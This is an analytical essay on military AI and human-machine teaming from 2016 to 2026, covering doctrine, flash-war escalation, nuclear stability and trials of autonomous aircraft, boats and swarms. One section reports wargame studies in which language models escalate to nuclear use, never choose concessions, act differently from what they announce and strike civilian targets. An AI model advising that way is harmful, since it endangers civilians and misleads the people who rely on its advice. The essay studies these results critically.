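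In 2012 the Board had worried mainly about operators who distrusted unmanned systems. Now it warned that too much trust and too little would both lead to misuse. It wanted machines that could detect when they were outside the conditions their designers had planned for. For example, a drone should detect that an enemy is feeding it false GPS signals and alert its operator. The Board also suggested giving crews a record of each learning system's training so that they would know what to expect from it, much as they might learn about a new colleague from a soldier's service history. Because a learning system can change in ways its first tests didn't cover, the Board wanted testing to continue throughout its life, with independent teams trying to defeat it at every stage.

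One of the Board's research proposals was to cut the time needed to produce the master plan for a day's air attacks from 12 hours to one, at a cost of about $25 million a year. A large operation could occupy 40 to 50 planners, who had to finish 24 hours before the attacks began. An enemy could exploit this delay by starting one operation as a decoy and switching to another when it was too late for the Americans to change their plan. Competing teams would face regular tests with shorter and shorter time limits, and the winner would have to prove itself at Red Flag, a large air-combat exercise.

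The Board warned that better software would not be enough without changes to staffing and working methods. The hour limit measures only the speed of planning, not the quality of the plan. If an analyst mistakes a school for a barracks and puts it on the target list, faster planning leaves 11 fewer hours for someone to notice the mistake. The Red Flag exercise could have tested quality, but the Board set no numerical standard for it.

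The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* objected that the Board had not examined catastrophic failures in any depth. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Board made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal weapons for offensive use. Both omissions matter because the Board wanted to speed up adoption across the Pentagon. In April 2017 Work started Project Maven, which used software to sort drone video. He left office that summer. The name "Third Offset" soon fell out of use, but interest in AI and autonomy continued.

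### Britain takes up the idea

Work had presented his plans in London in September 2015, and Britain's armed forces later produced their own version. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) examines how robots and AI might change conflict and how human-machine teams could give Britain an advantage. As a concept note, it explores ideas for future forces rather than guiding existing forces as doctrine does.

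The note also affected the debate about autonomous weapons. The ministry had previously reserved that term for machines "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon was. Even a Harpy that chooses a radar and dives into it would not have counted as autonomous, so a promise never to build autonomous weapons would not have required Britain to give up any existing weapon. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs in the concept note that the ministry was becoming more flexible.

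Teaming then moved into army plans and purchasing. The British Army (2022) titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams", and four months later the defence ministry published a contract notice for human-machine teaming. By 2024 British concept writers had turned their attention to headquarters. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), part of a project on future command and control, examines how commanders who work with machines make decisions.

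A study that RUSI published in 2024 with members of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology-policy group, makes teaming part of a joint US and British offset strategy. The strategy starts from a harder position than Work's, because China might match Western forces in quality while also having more weapons and fighting closer to home. RUSI recommends concentrating on a few uses within range of enemy missiles, such as better sensing and planning, cheap and expendable uncrewed forces, supply by uncrewed vehicles, and deception.

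RUSI expands on Work's argument about people. It argues that American and British forces let junior leaders improvise, have long experience of combining different kinds of troops, and do not promote officers mainly for loyalty, so rivals might get less from the same machines. The argument is plausible, but the study draws on three workshops, published literature and expert consultations, not a comparison of forces using similar equipment. RUSI also concedes that the West will have no obvious and lasting technological lead this time.

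### China's intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers say that machines first gave armies more physical power, networks then gave them more information, and AI will now shape command, weapons and planning. They call this last stage "intelligentized warfare". They expect the side with better data and algorithms to have the advantage because it could understand the situation sooner, direct many uncrewed systems at once and mislead the enemy's commanders. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as a future the armed forces should prepare for.

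Work predicted that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people. Chinese writing only partly supports him. Some writers expect people to withdraw from the loop as combat speeds up, and a few foresee a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Others want people to plan and machines to execute. A 2025 commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, argued that AI should support commanders and not replace them. The Communist Party also has a political reason for caution, since it insists on absolute control of the armed forces and unpredictable software could weaken that control.

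Weaknesses among its officers give the Chinese military its own reasons to want decision support. Its newspapers have complained for years about officers with "five incapables", who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software might help such officers, but those who cannot judge a situation would also struggle to notice errors in the software's assessment.

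Chinese specialists have written about this lack of trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles for a 2024 study. Many of the specialists doubted that China's military AI was reliable enough, citing poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerability to deception and systems whose reasoning nobody could explain. The articles are not official policy, and researchers seeking funding have a reason to stress unsolved problems. Still, their concerns resemble those of the Defense Science Board and are evidence against the idea that China will automate without hesitation.

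### From strategy to Air Force doctrine

*Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) brought teaming into guidance for serving U.S. Air Force personnel. According to ExecutiveGov, the note includes a section on human-machine teaming and draws on existing policy, law, research and expert advice. Another ExecutiveGov report says the Air Force describes China as building an intelligentized force powered by such teaming. Each country thus treats the other's investment as a reason for its own, as the Board did in 2016.

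Air University's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short official video, calls teaming a strategic advantage. It mentions uses of AI from logistics to guiding the uncrewed aircraft that will accompany fighters, and warns of biased data and cyber attacks. Self (2025), in *Air Force Doctrine Podcast*, explains that one aim of the Air Force was for airmen of all ranks to become "comfortable and capable" with AI tools. To demonstrate such a tool, the producers used a commercial AI program to generate the podcast's conversation about the note.

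Comfort and capability need separate measures. An airman who uses a planning program every day may be comfortable with it and still miss its errors. Instructors could test capability by planting known errors in the program's output and counting how many the airman finds (*c* in the chess calculation) and how many correct answers the airman rejects (*w*).

### Which promises could anyone measure?

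Robert Work called the Third Offset a hypothesis, and at the end of 2015 he expected the next budget to include about $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test it. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* observed that, unlike in the first two offsets, planners did not know what end state they were aiming for. That made it hard to say what result would count as failure.

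Besides the one-hour air plan, Work set two other specific goals. He said "shame on us" if, ten years later, the first thing through a breach in enemy defences was not an unmanned system, or if unmanned systems did not outnumber Army and Marine ground units. The second goal was easy to meet, since the Board counted more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft in 2016, already many times the number of battalions. The first is a better test because it concerns a dangerous task that soldiers would otherwise do. But American ground forces had little occasion to breach a defended line before the deadline in December 2025, so most of the evidence has to come from exercises.

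The larger promises are much harder to check. In *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), Work said teaming would help restore "the margin of operational superiority" and strengthen deterrence, but gave no figure for the margin. If no war breaks out, the cause might be human-machine teams, nuclear weapons, trade or a lack of desire to fight. For the second offset, Work could cite Soviet officers' conclusion that precision weapons would defeat their plans. Comparable evidence for the third would have to come from Chinese or Russian planning documents, which outsiders rarely see.

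Experimenters could more directly test the claim that human-machine teams outperform people or machines alone. They would give the same task to people, to the machine and to both together, with equal time and an opponent who tries to deceive them. They would need the machine-only group because, as chess players discovered, a team can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than its own software.

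## Fighting at machine speed and the risk of escalation

Some advocates of military AI expect software to do most of the fighting with little human involvement. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, called this "hyperwar" in a 2017 article that Marine Corps University later reprinted. They defined it as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. People would set broad goals, and machines would plan the attack, carry it out and adapt it.

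### The case for hyperwar

Allen and Husain argue mainly through two versions of a story about an American destroyer. In the first, a cyber attack disables the ship's sensors, a swarm of autonomous weapons strikes within minutes, and the captain abandons ship. In the second, set in May 2027, defensive software blocks the cyber attack within microseconds, infers in less than a second that a physical attack may follow, and sounds the alarm within ten seconds. The captain puts on a headset and launches a swarm of defensive aircraft with a sweep of his hand. Three weapons get through, but the ship survives. The captain later realises that nearly every step requiring a human had put the ship at risk.

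The article lists other advantages besides reaction time. Machines do not tire. A small force could gather at one point, attack and disperse before a larger enemy brought up reinforcements. A skill learned by one machine could be copied to all the others, so a drone might switch from attacking air defences to fighting other aircraft by loading a different neural network. But copying would spread mistakes just as quickly. If a network mistakes ambulances for rocket launchers, so will every drone that uses it.

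Some Chinese military writers expect a similar "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to keep up. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) thought China's armed forces might be more willing than America's to take people out of the loop, though they also valued human-machine collaboration and probably worried about control. According to the NZ Herald, she acknowledged that much of her research was speculative.

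Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, now uses the phrase himself. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he expected the change to take decades, as the incentives for speed gradually pushed people out of the loop. His think tank, CNAS, however, advertised the interview in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), which describes the world as "hurtling" towards that point.

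### Missiles, battles and political decisions

The destroyer's captain faces an attack that has already begun. Speed matters most then, because a crew may have only eight seconds to decide whether to fire at a fast sea-skimming missile. The captain still makes the decision to launch, much as an officer does by switching a Phalanx gun to automatic.

Moving forces usually makes a battle longer. Suppose a fleet's staff need 12 hours to plan an attack and the fleet needs 18 hours to sail 1,000 kilometres at 30 knots. Software that cuts the planning to one hour reduces the total from 30 hours to 19. Cutting that last hour to a second would shorten the total by only another 5 per cent and leave nobody time to read the plan.

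Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, makes a similar distinction in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast transcript. He is fairly relaxed about autonomous aircraft that fly a mission people have given them, even if they fight faster than a person could follow. He says people worry more about a commander in the Pacific who lets an algorithm choose the targets, sensors and weapons in a war with a large country.

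Political decisions to start, widen or end a war are different, because a threat or an offer works only if the other government has time to understand it and respond. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers leaned at first towards air strikes, then towards a naval blockade. Their recorded meetings lasted 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Allen and Husain claim that faster understanding would let a strategic commander dominate an opponent "consistently", but their story doesn't include a decision about whether to fight a war.

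### Flash war

Scharre's main worry about speed is a "flash war", named after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US regulators found that an investment firm had used a program to sell futures worth about $4 billion. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. Share prices plunged within minutes. They began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds.

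Something similar could happen between armed drones. Suppose one country programs its drones to follow any foreign drone that approaches, and to fire if a radar locks on to them. The other country's drones lock on to anything that follows them closely. Each rule may look cautious, and each country may have tested its own drones thoroughly, but when the drones meet, they start shooting within seconds. Neither country could have tested the combination, because it does not have the other's software. There is also no outside body that can stop both sides at once, as an exchange can halt trading.

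The comparison is limited because trading programs can go on trading indefinitely, while drones run out of missiles and reinforcements take time to arrive. A flash war that destroys a dozen drones is therefore much more plausible than one that destroys a country. The danger grows if governments have already placed large forces under automatic control, or if leaders have to respond to the first clash before they know it was an accident.

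### Why rivals might delegate anyway

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz warned that a government that fears losing a fast war may strike first or hand more decisions to machines, even if no system malfunctions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies this to nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision might adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch.

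Two rival countries could both delegate decisions to machines and both regret it, as a simple example shows. Suppose they are competing for something worth 10 points. If they are equally fast, each can expect 5. If only one delegates, its greater speed lets it take 3 points from the other. Each country that delegates also adds a risk of accidental war, which lowers both countries' expected scores by 1 point.

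| | B keeps people in each decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in each decision** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A delegates** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Country A does better by delegating whether or not B delegates. It gets 7 points instead of 5 if B keeps people involved, and 3 instead of 1 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 3 points each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had delegated. A promise to keep people involved would help only if each country could check that the other was keeping it, and, as with South Korea's sentry gun, an outsider could not tell by looking whether a person was involved.

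A country gains by delegating as long as the advantage from speed, here 3 points, is greater than the harm from accidents it brings on itself, here 1 point. If that harm were 4 points, both countries would do better to keep people in each decision, but they might still delegate if they underestimated the harm. Horowitz thinks such mistakes are likely early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. Later they may make the opposite mistake and distrust a system that has become reliable.

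The advantage from speed can also be smaller if a country has a secure second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, for example from submarines its enemy cannot find. Losing a fast battle would not leave such a country defenceless. If this cut the advantage in the example from 3 points to half a point, delegating would no longer be the better choice. Horowitz similarly predicts that the more confident governments are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. He is therefore more worried about North Korea than about the United States. He also stresses that there is almost no evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability, so the argument remains theoretical.

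The table adds the two countries' accident risks together, but in a flash war each country's machines would make the other's more dangerous. If each country lost another 3 points when both delegated, both would get 0. A would then want to delegate only if B did not. Either country could therefore use automation as a threat. If it delegated first and convinced its rival that it could not go back, the rival would do better not to delegate, getting 1 point instead of 0, and the first country would get 7.

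### Wargames and simulated leaders

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the results of a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous systems were common. Human players made the decisions for the countries involved. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems could cause unintended escalation, and that machines might be worse than people at recognising attempts to calm things down. The game helped them identify ways a crisis could go wrong, but they couldn't measure how often that would happen because they had no matching series of games without the machines.

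Language models later made such games easy to repeat. Payne summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

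Payne, who works at King's College London, ran a larger test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's action until both had chosen.

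| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because Payne's program replaced an already extreme choice with a more aggressive one, as it occasionally did to imitate an accident. No model used any of the eight options for making a concession. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions whose response Payne could follow.

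Small risks of an accident build up over many choices. The games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players, and 86 per cent of them had at least one accident. If every game had been of average length, a 6 per cent chance of an accident per choice would have produced that figure. Machines that make thousands of decisions in a battle would need a far lower error rate to avoid the same result.

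GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines also raised its share of wins from zero to 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained in one test may become aggressive when the time frame changes.

This is a useful warning for anyone who tests such models, but it is not evidence about machine speed, because Payne's deadline was a final turn and did not require the models to answer faster. A player who is losing on the last turn has little to gain from restraint, whether it has a second or a week to think. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Some comparisons rest on very few games. GPT-5.2 beat Claude 3–0 under deadlines, but if the two were equally good, GPT-5.2 would still win all three games by luck one time in eight.

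The rules may also have encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, which reduced the incentive to compromise, and the accidents always made matters worse. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic behaviour came from the role. The role cannot explain all of it, because Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did.

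*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models respect the legal rule against attacking civilian objects. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world. All three broke the rule, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average score for the civilian casualties that attacks might cause rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

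Drinkall's benchmark is useful for comparing models. An armed force choosing between two models can run both through the same crises and reject the one that bombs more civilian targets. Such tests can also reveal that a small change in wording alters a model's advice. Drinkall does not claim to predict how software adapted for the military would behave. The tests also cannot show how likely a real command is to start a war, because a real command has officers who can ignore the advice, lawyers who can object, and leaders who would have to live with the consequences. To learn about that, researchers would have to give real staffs the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary the time they have to decide.

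### Automated nuclear threats

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A government might try to make its threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer that attacks automatically if the enemy crosses a line. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested whether this kind of automated threat would work better than an ordinary one.

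More than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public took part in a survey experiment. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that people controlled the Russian weapons. The others read that a computer would launch them if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and the members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down.

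Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects meaningful but modest. They also note that the members of parliament were readier to give in to the automated threat even though they did not, on average, find it more believable. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The nine-point gap could also easily be due to chance, because with about 50 politicians in each group, a simple comparison of percentages has a standard error of up to ten points. The result for the public is much firmer, but the public would not decide whether to give in.

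Survey respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to prove that its system existed, but it would be unlikely to publish the program because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The government would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim might bring the same benefit without the danger.

The closest precedent is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it could not reach the leadership. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. On Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it kept a person in the loop and was meant to guarantee retaliation, which gives a leader less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The computer in the survey would instead raise the risk of a mistaken launch,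 because a sensor error could start the war.

Soviet sensors made such an error in 1983, when the early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. An automated system that relied on the same sensors would have had no officer to question the warning.

### How speed could buy time

Horowitz argues that AI in early warning could also make nuclear war less likely. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts needed eight minutes to detect and confirm a launch, and software cut that to two, the country's leaders would have about 28 minutes to decide instead of 22. They could use the extra time to check other sensors or telephone the other government.

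They would gain nothing if they spent the six minutes preparing to launch sooner, or if the enemy built faster missiles. The software would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. Horowitz replies that human watch officers train on simulations too, and that the software should be judged by whether it makes fewer mistakes than they do. But an officer like Petrov might find the software harder to overrule after seeing it work perfectly for years.

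Horowitz gives other reasons to doubt the worst predictions. Leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, and their war plans already account for defeat in a conventional war. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These reasons are weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and command systems. An attack on those systems during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one, and AI that a military adopts for ordinary intelligence work will also influence what its nuclear commanders see.

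AI might also weaken the second-strike capabilities that Horowitz's argument depends on, by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. He thinks this is harder than it sounds. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes a missile might take to reach it, and an attacker would have to hit almost every launcher at once. But a government could put its launchers on a more dangerous footing merely because it fears they are vulnerable.

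Horowitz proposes reducing the danger from accidents through an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent clashes between their navies. Governments would tell one another about their autonomous systems and discuss incidents. Such exchanges would address a problem Payne built into his games, where only the player whose move had escalated by accident knew it was an accident. A government told that an escalation was accidental would still need time to decide whether to believe it.

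## Trials of robotic aircraft, boats and vehicles, 2016–2026

The plans for faster warfare assumed that machines could fly, steer and fight with little human help. In October 2016, over California, three US Navy fighters released 103 small drones that kept formation without individual pilots. Over the next decade, the American armed forces gave machines harder tasks and began to measure how much people trusted them.

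### Learning to dogfight

*US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (Defense One, 2019) reports that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme set out to test trust between pilots and AI in a dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

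ACE began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams in a flight simulator. In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. An equally matched program would win all five fights only once in 32 matches, so luck is a poor explanation. Lockheed Martin's program came second and also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Lockheed program was trained.

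Pope and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In the contest, an aircraft scored only while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the scoring aircraft's nose. An untrained program almost never achieves that by chance, so it would have had no rewards to learn from. They therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low.

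They trained three programs to use different tactics by varying the rewards. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, one took damaging close-range shots that left it exposed, and one tended to take safer shots that scored less. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second. Training started with easy opponents and moved on to harder ones, including earlier versions of the same program. Each of the three took up to a month to reach its best performance.

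The simulator gave the program the opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor error. This mattered because the scoring cone was narrow. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about 150 feet in a fifth of a second, which spans almost three degrees if it crosses the program's path 3,000 feet away. A program that aimed at a position a fifth of a second old would miss unless it correctly predicted the opponent's movement. Lockheed's program also attacked head-on, which pilots avoid in training because they could collide.

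Pope and colleagues found that the same program produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The developers solved this by cutting off the extra digits during training, but a real radar's errors are far larger.

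### The X-62A

In December 2022 AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot aboard who could take over. They first fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems. In autumn 2023 the X-62A flew against ordinary F-16s with human pilots (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of each other.

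Officials declined to tell Breaking Defense (2024) who had won, citing national security, so outsiders cannot judge whether the AI fought better than the pilots. The public evidence is mostly about safety. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights, and Edwards Air Force Base, where they took place, says that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. An AI that had to be switched off on one flight in eight would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing all 21 without being switched off.

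The tests also left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore showed that a learned program could control a real fighter close to another aircraft, but not that it could find and follow an enemy who was jamming its radar. Two later programmes address parts of this gap. AIR is intended to study several aircraft working with incomplete information, and VENOM is intended to test AI in F-16s with ordinary combat equipment.

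### What the trust experiments measured

Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) concept, the pilot manages the wider battle while the AI handles the dogfight. This works only if the pilot checks the AI often enough to catch its mistakes and still has enough attention left to manage the battle. DARPA had test pilots practise this in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nine pilots each worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, measured their workload and recorded when they disengaged the agent, then compared these measurements with the pilots' own trust ratings. They concluded that trust can be measured during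 flight, but did not determine whether each pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

To judge whether a pilot trusts the agent too much or too little, researchers need to know how often and how quickly it fails, as well as how often the pilot checks it. Suppose one pilot checks the agent every two seconds and another, who evidently trusts it more, checks every ten. If the agent sometimes dives towards the ground at 300 feet a second from a height of 1,000 feet, the second pilot may look up too late. If it never fails like this, the first pilot is wasting attention that should go to the wider battle.

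Later results have the same limitation. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded, pilots used an aid that guided their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. Their performance and trust rose, and their mental workload fell. The better performance is a gain, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights with another aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. They describe trust as varying over time as conditions change, so one questionnaire after training would be a poor guide to how a pilot will behave months later.

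### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is using the lessons of ACE to develop its own loyal wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes them as jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside fighters such as the F-35. They are supposed to extend the fighters' sensors and weapons and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face.

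Suppose an F-35 pilot suspects that enemy fighters are ahead and sends a CCA to search the area. The CCA plans its route, avoids other aircraft and reports what its sensors detect. The pilot selects a target and authorises an attack. The CCA then moves into position and launches a missile, which guides itself to the target. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the CCA attacks only if the pilot approves.

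The Air Force tested part of this sequence on 15 July 2026. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from the investor site Primary Ignition, reports that the software on Anduril's aircraft received data on a virtual target, a human operator authorised the attack, and the aircraft fired a real missile. Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reports that General Atomics' aircraft fired the same type of missile from its internal bay in a later test. Such launches are necessary, but they provide little evidence about whether a pilot could tell during a battle that the target was the right one.

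Australia had already tried a more complete version in December 2025 with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F tracked a jet-powered target drone and shared the data, and the Ghost Bat moved to a better firing angle. After an operator aboard a separate radar aircraft authorised the attack, the Ghost Bat destroyed the drone with its missile. This division of tasks spares the fighter pilot a decision but makes the attack depend on radio links between three aircraft.

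The two American aircraft first flew in August and October 2025. 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) reports that General Atomics suspended flights in early 2026 after one of its aircraft crashed, then later resumed them. The Air Force ordered both types into production in June, four months ahead of schedule. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), 500 by 2032. Meeting both targets could require adding almost 350 aircraft in two years.

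Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply the software, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. Buying the software separately lets the Air Force replace a poor program without replacing the aircraft, and it will pay the full licence fee only for software that provides a useful combat capability. The drawback is that pilots cannot learn how the software will behave until the Air Force chooses it. If the Air Force later changes supplier, they will have to learn again when to doubt the software.

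### How many machines can one person supervise?

The US Army has had trouble reducing the number of people needed to operate each robot. It wants "human-machine integrated formations" in which a robot, not a soldier, makes the first contact with the enemy. In a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers in modified Bradley armoured vehicles controlled robots converted from old M113 carriers. Each robot needed two people, one to drive and one to operate its sensors and weapon. In 2024 the Army tried a wider mix of ground robots and drones with infantry in California. In 2025 it cancelled its purpose-built Robotic Combat Vehicle, partly because a cheap drone could destroy such an expensive vehicle.

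Those robots took soldiers out of the most dangerous position but did not reduce the number of people needed. DARPA's swarm programme, OFFSET, changed the operator's job. Commanders chose tasks for the swarm, such as "survey this building", instead of steering individual robots. Oregon State University compares these tasks to plays in American football. Software picked suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes and replaced one another when their batteries ran low.

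*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In the last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, teams deployed up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots in a mock town, along with simulated vehicles. A single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset usually directed the swarm. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates exceeded the overload threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

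That figure probably understates how hard the job would be for a soldier. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system since 2017. Other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an earlier model for visual workload, which would not have shown a sudden rise in what the commander had to look at.

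The exercise also left out the hardest decision, which is judging from a blurred image whether a person is carrying a rifle or a spade. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and the robots looked up what each marker meant.

Suppose each drone in a swarm finds one possible target every ten minutes, and the commander has to examine each one before an attack. The time needed for each check then limits the size of the swarm:

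| Time to check one target | Drones one person can supervise |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 120 |
| 30 seconds | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 5 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the commander does nothing else and that the targets appear at even intervals. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can send 100 robots to search a town, but not that the same person could responsibly approve attacks by all of them. An armed force that wants both a swarm of that size and responsible approval of its attacks must add people, accept fewer attacks or leave more target identification to software.

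### Replicator's two-year deadline

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted air and sea drones cheap enough to lose, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Seven months before the August 2025 deadline, with a new administration about to take office, Robertson (2025) reported on the plan's doubtful prospects in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Press accounts put deliveries by the deadline in the hundreds, so Replicator missed its central goal, although it got some weapons to the forces faster than the Pentagon's usual process would have.

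Trials at sea exposed technical problems. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of about 30 robotic boats stopped during a Navy test off California in May 2025, after their software rejected commands. Stopping was a safety measure, but a motionless boat can endanger other vessels. In another test that summer, one boat stalled and a second hit it and vaulted over its deck. In another accident, a robotic boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed such failures to software faults and human mistakes, including poor communication between the boats' systems and control software from another company.

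Some aircraft also failed in trials. Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones, a type the Pentagon had chosen for Replicator, crashed during Air Force tests in Florida in late 2025. Crashes are a normal part of testing, and a programme without any may not be testing hard enough, but crashes are more worrying when the buyer has already committed to large orders.

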